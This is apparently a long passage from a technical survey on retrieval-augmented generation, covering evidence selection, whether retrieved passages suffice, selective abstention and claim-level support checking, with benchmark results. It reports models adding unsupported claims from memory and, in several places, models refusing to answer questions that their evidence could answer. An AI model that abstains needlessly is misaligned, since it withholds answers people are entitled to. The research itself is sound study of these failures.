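For the Hemingway question, selection should produce a span about the war from P1 and the date from P2. No span names a publisher, so the plan has no sentence about one. If the answer names Scribner's anyway, comparing the sentence with its spans shows that the writing step added it. If a passage had named the publisher but no span included it, the fault would be in selection. The wrong date would pass through all three steps because it comes from the document.

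This diagnosis is less precise when the steps are less separate. In the prompted version of the method, the writing step receives the documents with the spans marked, so it can also use the text around them. The variant that human annotators later rated combines planning and writing in a single model call. Of 109 sentences that annotators had judged unsupported, Slobodkin and colleagues found that the spans partly supported about 42%. The missing details were often in the same sentence as the span or in the next one.

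*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) separates the steps more strictly. The model first writes a small program, which might merge sentence 2 with sentence 101 and specify what to emphasize. Other operations paraphrase, shorten or copy a sentence. Each operation works on the sentences named in the program, and those sentences become the citation. A judge model can then check each operation separately. On two sets of questions, the output followed from the input in 85.8% and 95.5% of operations. When an operation fails, the program shows its input sentences and its output.

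*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) has no writing stage. It answers questions about research papers using only verbatim spans. It cannot invent a claim, but it can return an irrelevant span or miss a relevant one.

A plain string search can fail to match genuine quotations to their source. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions on Canadian law, checks quotations against the statutes separately for each of the two models that produce them, so a failed match can be traced to one model. One of the models often joined the opening of a provision to a later subparagraph and left out the text between. Searching only for the whole string would have labelled these quotations as fabricated, so the checker also searches for each fragment separately. A selection step that used a plain string search would discard such spans and lose the facts in them.

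### Writing first and searching for support afterwards

The third arrangement reverses the order. The generator writes an answer, the software splits it into sentences, and a second search looks for text that supports each one.

Suppose this search finds a library catalogue that names Scribner's as Hemingway's publisher. The catalogue supports the claim, but the generator was never given it, so finding it afterwards does not show where the claim came from. If the search finds no source, the claim may be false, the collection may not cover it, or the second search may have failed. The search may also return a wrong source because it is the sentence that most resembles the claim. Yeginbergen and colleagues point out that the most similar span is not necessarily the best evidence.

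An evidence record narrows the problem, because the second search can be limited to what the generator received. *LAQuer* (2025) similarly notes that without stored links between sentences and their sources, a system has to search the whole source. Reconstructing the links is still hard. Wan and colleagues tested three methods on answers whose source sentences people had marked. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of proposed sentences that are correct with the share of correct sentences that are found. Similarity search scored 0.1 out of 100, prompting a model 7.8, and reconstructing the answer as a program 47.4.

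Adding citations after the answer is written can still work well for readers who only want something to check. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods that cite while writing with four that add citations afterwards, nearly all using the same small Llama model. Human evaluators found every claim backed by its source in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers cited during writing. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but included far fewer of the reference citations (27% against 74%). The methods differed in more than the timing of the citations, so timing may not explain all of these results.

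Some systems draft an answer before selecting the evidence for the final one. *VeriCite* (2025) drafts an answer with citations, extracts supporting evidence from each passage, and then writes a final answer from cited statements. An investigator would need to keep the draft and the cited statements too, because the final rewrite can change a previously supported claim.

### What selecting first does to answers and checking

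Slobodkin and colleagues compared their method with prompting the same model, a 2023 Gemini model, to cite whole documents while writing. Human annotators rated both on question answering and on summaries of several news articles.

| | Citing while writing | Selecting first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers: sentences fully supported by their citations | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Answers: helpfulness (1 to 5) | 4.7 | 4.5 |
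| Answers: time to check | 59 s | 35 s |
| Summaries: sentences fully supported by their citations | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Summaries: fluency (1 to 5) | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Summaries: time to check | 47 s | 22 s |

Checking was faster, presumably because there was much less to read. The cited text for one sentence averaged 48 tokens, compared with 2,153 when the model cited whole documents. Short citations also make the test of support stricter. A sentence that includes a detail from the line after the cited span fails the test, though it would pass if the whole document were cited. This may explain part of the drop for summaries.

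The gain is much larger when measured by an automatic judge than by human raters. The automatic judge scored support in the answers at 49.8% for citing while writing and 89.3% for selecting evidence first, a gap of almost 40 points. The gap in the human ratings was 7 points.

Wan and colleagues, using GPT-4o, found a larger improvement in citations but worse answers. On long-form questions, their program method raised the F1 score for citing the right documents from 55.4 to 94.4. The share of sentences without a citation fell from 40% to zero, but this follows from the design, since every operation has to name its inputs. Overlap with the reference answers fell from 39.4 to 32.3. On shorter factual questions, the citation score rose from 62.7 to 87.1, and the score for containing the right answers fell from 44.0 to 41.0. Human ratings showed a smaller loss of correctness than these automatic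 scores. Both studies used models that are now old, and the effects may differ in size today.

People who check answers faster can also miss more errors. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers were right, with or without highlighting that linked the answer to facts in the question. With highlights, they took 47 seconds on average instead of 62, but they recognized only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% without. The result may not fully carry over to retrieved passages, since the highlights marked text in the question, but it is still a reason to measure how many errors people catch as well as how fast they work.

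### What the extra step can lose

A selection step can discard the fact that the answer needs. Recski and colleagues tested eleven selector configurations on 100 query-passage pairs in which they had marked the relevant text by hand. The best overall found 45% of the marked words, and 65% of what it selected was marked. A selector that chose more text found 73% of the marked words, but only 34% of its selection was marked. A selector can miss half the marked words and still keep the fact, since spans can repeat one another, and the annotators found the task subjective. Even so, these selectors are too unreliable to assume that evidence missing from the selection was also missing from the retrieved passage.

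*CURATOR* (Dasgupta and Parikh, 2026) found that pretrained decision models identified evidence less reliably the more spans they had to judge at once. Training a model specifically for large sets of spans helped, and answers improved most when the prompt had little room.

A short calculation shows why an extra step needs to earn its place. Let $r$ be the probability that retrieval delivers a needed fact, $s$ the probability that selection then keeps it, and $w$ the probability that the writer then states it. The fact appears in the answer with probability

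$$r \times s \times w$$

If $r = 0.9$ and $w = 0.95$, a system without selection states the fact 86% of the time. Adding a selector with $s = 0.8$ lowers this to 68%, and a perfect writer would raise it only to 72%. With numbers like these, selection makes answers less complete, so any benefit has to come from fewer unsupported claims or easier checking.

*RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025) searched automatically for good pipelines among 46,080 possible designs and never selected passage compression. The search tried only about 0.2% of the designs and did not reward good citations, so its results are stronger evidence about answer quality than about traceability.

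Keeping the rejected text available limits the damage from a selection fault. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) ranks all the candidate sentences instead of choosing a fixed set, so a reader can keep going down the list if the first few are not enough to judge the claim. In its user study, people read fewer sentences and judged claims more accurately with the ranked list. An evidence record should likewise include the spans that the selector rejected, because without them nobody can tell a selection fault from a retrieval fault.

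A single hand-over also prevents the generator from getting more evidence. If the passages don't name a publisher, the Hemingway generator can abstain, but it cannot trigger another search. Some gaps may become noticeable only in a draft. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (Chong, 2026) tested every combination of four additions to a RAG pipeline on 24 queries. A completeness check after writing helped most, scoring 4.31 out of 5 by itself, compared with 4.11 for the other three additions together. The best combination took about twice as long as the basic pipeline. Search agents go further by letting the model search again while it works.

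### Why the record does not keep out model memory

Saving the passages does not change how the generator writes. The generator can still add a publisher from model memory, and the record will show only that no passage contained one.

A model's use of memory is harder to notice when the passages agree with what it remembers. A model that knows Hemingway's biography could write the claim about his war service without using P1, and the record would look the same. The record shows what evidence was available, but separate tests of citation faithfulness are needed to tell whether the model relied on it.

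In one of Yeginbergen and colleagues' methods, software restricts the model to the cited document's text while it writes a quotation. This guarantees a genuine quotation, but the model has already written the preceding claim without that restriction. Selecting spans from the source first puts the evidence before the claim, though the model writing the answer can still add to it. Recski and colleagues' verbatim answers rule out such additions because no model composes the text, but the selector's training still affects which spans it picks.

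## Testing whether the retrieved evidence was enough

An evidence record shows which passages the generator received, but someone still has to judge whether they were enough to answer the question. If they were, a better search was unnecessary. If they were not, the generator should have abstained, and an investigator has to find out why the necessary evidence was missing.

### Relevant passages, matching strings and sufficient evidence

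A passage can be relevant to a question without answering it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that error 404 means a server cannot find a page is highly relevant but doesn't answer the question, while a passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient.

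A simple test is to search the passages for the reference answer as a string of text, but the string can appear in insufficient evidence. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a question asking when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director, and another gives his year of birth, 1969. The second passage contains the answer but doesn't connect Bong to the film, so only the two together are sufficient. This is why *SURE-RAG* (2026) treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages. String matching can also miss an answer that is present in a different format, since "13 August 1896" does not match "August 13, 1896".

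Chen, Hua and Xiao also found that word overlap is a poor measure of sufficiency. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, they counted how many of a question's words appeared in the passage. This count separated answerable questions from questions on unrelated subjects in 99.3% of pairs, but from unanswerable questions about the same passage in only 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The definition

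The usual definition of sufficient evidence comes from Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, a study from Google that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. For a question $q$ and passages $C$:

$$C \text{ is sufficient for } q \iff \text{there is an answer } a \text{ that is plausible for } q \text{ given } C$$

"Plausible" means that $a$ could answer the question. If the question asks for a birthplace, $a$ has to be a location. Joren and colleagues also give the definition in words, requiring the passages to contain everything needed for a definitive answer. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient.

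When a question requires several steps, a reader may combine facts from different passages but may not invent the links between them. For example, passages that state only that Bob's mother was born in New York are not sufficient to determine where Bob was born. They become sufficient if they also state that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Ambiguous passages are sufficient only if they also contain what a reader needs to resolve the ambiguity. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" could refer to Paris, France or Paris, Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille shows that it means France. The question can also be ambiguous. Someone might ask what sport Mia plays when the passages describe two Mias, a basketball player from New York and a volleyball player from California. Joren and colleagues count these passages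 as sufficient because they distinguish the two women and give an answer for each.

The Ali example shows that the formula is looser than Joren and colleagues intend. France is surely a plausible answer for somebody who lives in Paris, so they must rely mainly on the requirement of a definitive answer to rule out such cases.

Since the definition requires only that some answer exist, a person or judge model can apply it without a reference answer. An entailment check instead tests whether the passages support one particular answer, usually the reference. Passages that support the reference answer are sufficient, but so are passages that support a different answer. Suppose a user asks the Hemingway system only when *A Farewell to Arms* appeared. P2 gives 1928, so the evidence is sufficient, although the answer is wrong. A stricter definition that required a true answer couldn't be applied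 in a running system, where nobody has the reference answer yet.

A yes-or-no label can't show that evidence is partial. The Hemingway passages were insufficient for the original three-part question but sufficient for two of its parts, the date and the source of inspiration. For this reason, Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scores each part of a question separately. *CLADE* (2026) deals with evidence that narrows down the answer without settling it, which Joren and colleagues also class as insufficient.

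### How well a judge model recognizes sufficient evidence

Joren and colleagues tested judge models on 115 pairs of questions and passages. People had labeled whether the passages were sufficient to answer each question, without using the reference answers. The researchers chose hard cases, in which insufficient passages often named the person or thing in the question. The most accurate judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt. They prompted it to list the smaller questions it would need to answer, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, then work through them and give a label.

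| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% | No |
| FLAMe, a smaller judge model | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | No |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Search for the answer string | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% | Yes |

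Precision is the share of "sufficient" labels that were right, and recall is the share of sufficient cases that the method found. The entailment model missed more than a quarter of the sufficient cases, which is expected because it accepts only the reference answer. An accuracy of 93% on 115 cases means eight errors, and the true accuracy could plausibly be between 87% and 96%.

Sufficiency is harder to judge when the cases being compared are similar. Chen, Hua and Xiao ran the same prompt on GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, using pairs of cases built from the same example, one with sufficient evidence and one without. The two cases might differ in only one passage. The model scored 78.4%, with half a point for each tie, where it gave both cases the same label. Ties accounted for most of the lost points. The researchers also built a small scorer that reads only the question and the passages. It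 ranked 83.7% of the pairs correctly and typically took 36.5 milliseconds per question.

A judge model may also rely on facts it learned in training. In *INTEGROUND*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave judges statements with all, some or none of their supporting evidence. On general science facts, GPT-4o labelled 97% of the complete sets correctly but only 34% of the incomplete ones, while an entailment model labelled 77% and 84% correctly, respectively. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill gaps in the evidence with knowledge they already have. The problem was much smaller on MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions, where GPT-4o recognized 84% of the incomplete sets. These are older models, but a judge trained on text that names Hemingway's publisher might still label the three passages sufficient, and the investigator would then stop looking for a fault in the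 search.

Human annotations avoid this risk. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) counts retrieved evidence as sufficient if it contains a complete set of the evidence annotators marked for a claim. This method can underestimate a retriever that finds good evidence the annotators did not list.

### What the 2024 models did with and without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues then used the Gemini judge to label the questions in three standard benchmarks. It labeled the evidence insufficient for about 23% of questions in FreshQA, which comes with hand-picked web pages, about 56% in HotpotQA, and about 55% in MuSiQue. The MuSiQue figure is odd because they used the part of the dataset whose questions are meant to be answerable from the supplied passages. Mistakes by the judge may explain part of that figure.

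On the 115 human-labelled cases, the answers did not depend on the judge's idea of sufficiency:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
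| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All four models gave some wrong answers despite sufficient evidence, so better retrieval alone could not have fixed every error. But "wrong" here means different from the reference answer. In some benchmark cases the source contradicted the reference, so a model that followed its passages faithfully was marked wrong.

On the three benchmarks, the larger models were often correct without sufficient evidence. Joren and colleagues give the range as 35% to 62%, though their breakdown by dataset runs from 33% to 61%. Either range is far above the 10% to 23% in the human-labelled cases. Part of the difference comes from the questions. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and GPT-4o answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no passages. In other cases, a model combined partial evidence with its own knowledge.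 One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The passages listed the actresses but not their roles, so the model had to supply the role itself. Joren and colleagues score such an answer as correct, but a check against the passages would mark the role as a grounding error.

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given passages. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. Gemini's figures are weaker evidence for this than the large drop implies, because they appear to come from FreshQA, where 77% of the questions had sufficient evidence. A perfect system would have abstained on about 23% of them, so most of Gemini's drop was desirable.

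More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any passages and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. The first figure appears to cover all the questions, and the second only those for which the search didn't find sufficient passages. Those questions may have been harder to begin with.

### Newer models

For the strongest models of late 2026, missing evidence seems to matter more than distraction. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about long PDF documents, with the pages supplied as images. It compared answers from three retrieved pages with answers from the pages that annotators had marked as evidence. When the retrieved pages included all the marked ones, the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 was only 1.9 to 4.2 percentage points lower than with the marked pages alone.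 When at least one marked page was missing, it was 35 to 39 points lower.

The older Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash lost 20 and 26 points, respectively, even when every marked page was present. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The newer models also had trouble reading the evidence, and the best reached only 81.7% when given exactly the right pages.

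A model's instructions strongly affect whether it abstains. Mohammadi gave Claude Haiku 4.5 reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. The model made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts. The rate fell to zero after Mohammadi told the model to answer only from the material and to say when something was missing. When a stronger model judged the answers, the two rates were 85% and 2%. The test has only 30 cases, but the effect is very large.

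Results for small open models are less consistent. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 of them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the questions with insufficient documents, and some refused nearly 30% of those with sufficient ones. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that small models with a similar instruction answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing. One likely reason for the gap is that Chen, Hua and Xiao used passages that come close to answering the question, which are more likely to prompt an answer than irrelevant ones.

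In the same study of misleading context, the models answered 13.6% to 74.3% of questions when a passage supported a wrong answer. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, such a passage can count as sufficient evidence, and repeating its answer is not a grounding error.

A model can also err by abstaining when it has enough evidence to answer. Itai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 25.9% of questions on average, compared with 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

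### Combining sufficiency with support

An investigator can narrow down where a fault lies by knowing whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question (sufficiency) and whether they back up a given claim (support). The examples in the table come from questions about when *A Farewell to Arms* was published and which defendant, Price or Torres, received the longer sentence.

| | The passages support the claim | The passages do not support the claim |
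|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence | There is no grounding error. If the claim is false, the fault is in the documents or in the choice among them. Example: "It appeared in 1928", from P2. | The generator had enough evidence and departed from it. Example: "It appeared in 1929", although P2 gives 1928. |
| Insufficient evidence | The generator stayed within its evidence, but the answer is incomplete. Somebody needs to trace the missing part. Example: "Torres received four years." | The generator should have left the claim out. The search may or may not have failed as well. Example: "Torres received the longer sentence." |

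There is most reason to blame the generator for an unsupported claim when the retrieved evidence was sufficient, because the generator needed nothing more. The claim can still be true, as 1929 is. Even so, a different search might have prevented the error. The Gemini 2.5 models misread pages that they read correctly when given no other pages, so a retriever can cause errors by adding distracting text to the right evidence.

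When a question has several parts, the investigator should judge whether the evidence was enough for the part that the claim answers. The Hemingway passages were enough to establish the date but not the publisher, so labeling them insufficient for the whole question would wrongly blame retrieval for an invented date. Some claims answer no part of the question. The claim that *A Farewell to Arms* was Hemingway's first novel is one of these, so the missing publisher does not explain that error.

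Mistakes in labeling whether the evidence was sufficient carry over into the diagnosis. Suppose 200 of 1,000 unsupported claims were written from sufficient evidence, and a judge is right 93% of the time on both sufficient and insufficient evidence. The judge would correctly label 186 of the 200 as sufficient but also mislabel 56 of the other 800. Of the 242 claims that would then seem to be the generator's fault alone, 23% would be misdiagnosed. Checking whether each claim is supported also introduces errors.

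### When missing evidence is not the retriever's fault

Retrieved evidence may be insufficient because the search failed, the collection lacks the answer, or the question is ambiguous. No search can find a publisher that none of the documents names, so an investigator has to check the collection as well as the evidence record before blaming the search. In one ambiguous benchmark question, the user asked for the spouse of "a cast member" of a film without saying which one, and more passages about the cast would not have shown whom the user meant.

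Some questions cannot be answered with one search. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a user who asks for the specifications of the server in Project X. The project documents give only the server's ID, and the specifications are in another database. The retriever may have done well with the query it received, but the system needed a second query containing the ID. When Google's newer system classifies the evidence as insufficient, it therefore searches again, guided by a note of what is missing, instead of immediately refusing to answer.

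An unsupported claim counts as a generator error even if the search also failed. Abstentions need tracing as well. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* distinguishes cases where the model finds the evidence insufficient from cases where a software rule overrides the model's verdict, because the user sees the same result in both.

### Answering selectively

The simplest use of a sufficiency label is to abstain whenever the evidence is insufficient. Joren and colleagues advise against this, because the system would lose all the answers that models get right without sufficient evidence. They combine the label with the model's confidence instead:

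1. A judge model labels the passages as sufficient ($s = 1$) or insufficient ($s = 0$). Joren and colleagues used FLAMe, which is cheaper than Gemini.
2. The generator estimates its confidence $c$ that its answer is correct. Gemini and GPT-4o gave their two most likely answers with a probability for each. For an open model, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether an answer was right.
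3. A logistic regression, fitted to earlier answers, combines the two numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 s)}}$$

4. The system gives its answer if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and should raise selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose a system answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it abstains on 30 of them, including 24 it would have got wrong, its coverage falls to 70% and its selective accuracy rises from 60% to 77% (54/70).

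Adding the sufficiency label to the confidence score raised accuracy on the questions the model answered by 2% to 10%. The gain was more than 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only a small share of the questions, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the label's regression weight was zero and there was no gain. FLAMe could process only 1,600 tokens at a time, so the system split longer evidence into stretches and counted all of it as sufficient if any one stretch was. It would miss evidence that is sufficient only in combination, like the two *Parasite* passages, if the passages fell into different stretches.

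Training a model to abstain proved difficult. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a small Mistral model on examples in which 20% of the answers were "I don't know". On MuSiQue, it then abstained on about 2% of questions or fewer, down from 11.8% before training. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that one training method reduced needless refusals while another increased them. A check outside the generator avoids such side effects, but it also prevents some answers when the evidence is sufficient. When Chen, Hua and Xiao put their scorer in front of the 12 small models, the models answered 51% of the insufficient cases, down from 64%, and 78% of the sufficient ones, down from 86%.

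Selective answering aims for correct answers, but a correct answer can lack support in the retrieved passages. If a model learned the name of Hemingway's publisher in training, its confidence score can exceed the threshold even when no passage names the publisher. The user then receives a true answer that is still a grounding error. A system that has to stay within its documents must withhold unsupported answers even when confidence is high, including some that are correct.

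## Checking each claim against the retrieved passages

An investigator who knows whether the evidence was sufficient still needs to know which claims it supports. A checker, either a person or a program, compares each claim only with the passages in the evidence record. For the Hemingway answer, the checker should mark the claims about the war service and the year 1928 as supported, the claim about the publisher as unsupported, and "It was his first novel" as contradicted.

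These verdicts show only whether the retrieved passages support a claim, not whether the claim is true, what caused it or whether the generator used the passage that supports it.

### From an answer to a set of verdicts

A typical check has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Restore any context that a claim lost when it left its sentence.
3. Find the passages that bear on each claim.
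4. Decide whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
5. Combine the verdicts into a result for the whole answer.

A program can split an answer into too few claims or too many. If the answer had stated in one sentence that the novel appeared in 1928 and that Scribner's published it, a checker that treated this as a single claim might find the date in P2 and pass the whole sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error. Splitting also has no natural end, as Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York yields one claim per state, and also the claim that California exists. Such trivial claims inflate the score. If a program also extracted "Hemingway served in the First World War"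 from the first sentence of the Hemingway answer, faithfulness would rise from 2/4 to 3/5 without any change to the answer.

Most errors in splitting text may be minor in practice. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 split passages. The reviewers found problems in 11, mainly slight changes of meaning, and correcting them barely affected the scores.

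Pronouns can cause more serious errors. In "It was his first novel", "it" refers to *A Farewell to Arms*, but P3 calls *The Sun Also Rises* Hemingway's debut. A checker that sees only the sentence and P3 could therefore mark the claim as supported. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) discarded about 42% of the statements they collected from 14 fact-checking benchmarks because a language model, given each statement alone, classed them as ambiguous or unverifiable. One of these statements was "This is not considered overpopulation."

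Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing for missing context by writing a second version of the claim with as much context as possible and checking both versions. If the verdict changes, they count the missing context as a problem. Their extraction program, Claimify, drops a sentence if its context does not settle what it means. This avoids checking the wrong claim but leaves the sentence unchecked. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes another compromise, which uses small pieces of a claim to find evidence and then scores that evidence against the full claim.

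The third step fails when a claim depends on more than one passage. For example, "*A Farewell to Arms* came out after *The Sun Also Rises*" follows from P2 and P3 together, so a checker that reads one passage at a time will wrongly flag it.

The fourth step is hardest when the claim reuses the passage's words or numbers. In one example from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the passage gives weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy as the recommended time for a 3D ultrasound, and weeks 24 to 30 as the time for the best pictures. The answer gives weeks 20 to 32 as the time for the best pictures, which is unsupported even though both numbers appear in the passage.

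Fair inferences are also hard to classify. "*A Farewell to Arms* appeared ten years after the First World War ended" follows from P2 only if the reader knows that the war ended in 1918. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* finds that about 9% of the sentences in its collection of machine-written summaries need outside knowledge in this way. One summary stated that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters Tournament, but the article mentioned only that he had worn a green jacket, which the winner receives. A checker needs a rule for such cases, and checkers with different rules will report different scores for the same answers.

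In the last step, a developer can report the share of supported claims or reject any answer that contains an unsupported one. Rejecting whole answers makes the checker's false alarms matter more, because one wrongly flagged claim is enough to reject an answer. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, the developer will reject an answer whose ten claims are all supported about 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$).

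### Disagreement about support

Much of the research on automatic checkers uses RAGTruth, a corpus by Niu and colleagues. Six models answered questions, summarized news and described businesses from structured data, producing 17,790 responses to 2,965 inputs. Two annotators checked each response, marking every stretch of text that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it and classing it as evident or subtle. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but on only 78.8% of the marked stretches. Niu and colleagues counted true statements that were not in the source as errors, but tagged them separately so that other researchers can choose not to count them.

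Later annotators found many more errors in the same material. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, report that RAGTruth++, a re-annotation of 408 responses, raised the number of stretches of text marked as errors from 86 to 865. The tenfold increase probably reflects a stricter standard as well as errors that the first annotators overlooked. Yu, Zhang and colleagues then revised the labels in their evaluation set of 2,675 responses. A language model picked out 1,546 responses where it disagreed with the original labels, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They marked errors in 676 responses that had none before. In one, the source described an illness that had affected 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response read "100 passengers and 5 crew". Others stated a cautious inference as fact.

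Seo and colleagues found that 6.7% of 1,749 benchmark items had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. Pairs of annotators spent about four minutes on each of the 344 most doubtful items and agreed on only 52.4% of them. In one item, the article called a football club "United" and the statement called it the "Red Devils"; a reader who follows Manchester United would accept the statement. Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous items dropped MiniCheck, a small model trained for checking, from second place to fifth in a comparison of checkers.

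Long passages make the task even harder. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators for a new RAG dataset called TRIVIA+. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. *VeriTrail* (2025) attributes some disagreements among its annotators to errors and others to reasonable differences in how they read the claim or the evidence.

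### Entailment models, judge models and changes in probability

An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and estimates whether the claim follows from the passage. General entailment models learn this from pairs of sentences, while MiniCheck and AlignScore specialize in comparing claims with documents. A judge model is a general language model prompted to make the same judgment. It needs no special training but usually costs more to run.

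A different approach measures how much more probable a sentence becomes when the passages are present. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, uses a language model, the scorer, that did not write the answer. The scorer computes the probability of each token in a sentence $y$ twice, once with the passages $C$ and once without any:

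$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p(y_i \mid C, y_{1:i-1})}{p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $y_i$ is the $i$-th token. A large gap suggests that the sentence depends on the passages, so the method flags sentences with a small gap. The gap is zero if the passages leave the token probabilities unchanged, and $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$ if they raise the probability of every token from 0.1 to 0.6.

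Bouke compared this method with trained checkers and a judge on the same sentences. The scores in the table are AUC values. AUC is the probability that a checker ranks a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Checker | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
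| General entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Judge model | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

With a very small scorer, the probability gap used about one forty-seventh of the judge's computing power and still scored 0.717 on RAGTruth. But MiniCheck, the more relevant comparison, was far more accurate and needed only about 1.7 times as much computing power as the small scorer. The probability gap therefore seems most useful where no trained checker suits the subject or language.

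The Hemingway answer shows the method's weaknesses. A scorer that learned about Hemingway's war service in training may give claim 1 a high probability even without P1, so the gap is small and the method flags a supported claim. This probably explains the poor results on short factual answers. The method may also miss the contradicted claim, "It was his first novel", because the words "debut novel" in P3 make it more likely. Finally, the gap measures how much the scorer relies on the passages, and the generator may rely on them more or less.

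A related test removes one passage at a time and reports the one whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most. Three annotators checked the reported passage for 120 sentences that the evidence did support, and judged that it fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly in 82.5%. If two passages contain the same fact, removing either one may barely change the sentence's probability. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the generator's internals to trace which earlier text contributed to each part of the answer, which requires access to the model's weights.

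Other comparisons favour judge models. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, GPT-5 found 71% of the unfaithful sentences, and 70% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. For MiniCheck, the figures were 26% and 55%. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck lagged most on claims that required several steps of reasoning. They also found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of 12 general models.

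Results depend heavily on the test material. Chen and colleagues trained a detector that reached an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.996 on errors that a model had produced on request, but only 0.671 on the naturally occurring errors in RAGTruth. On TRIVIA+, a judge's F1 was 0.72 for contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 for longer ones. The trained detector's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.50 over the same ranges.

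### Reading in windows and then as a whole

Yu and colleagues designed RT4CHART for claims whose evidence is easy to miss or spread over several passages. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims. It does not see the passages, so they cannot influence how it words the claims.
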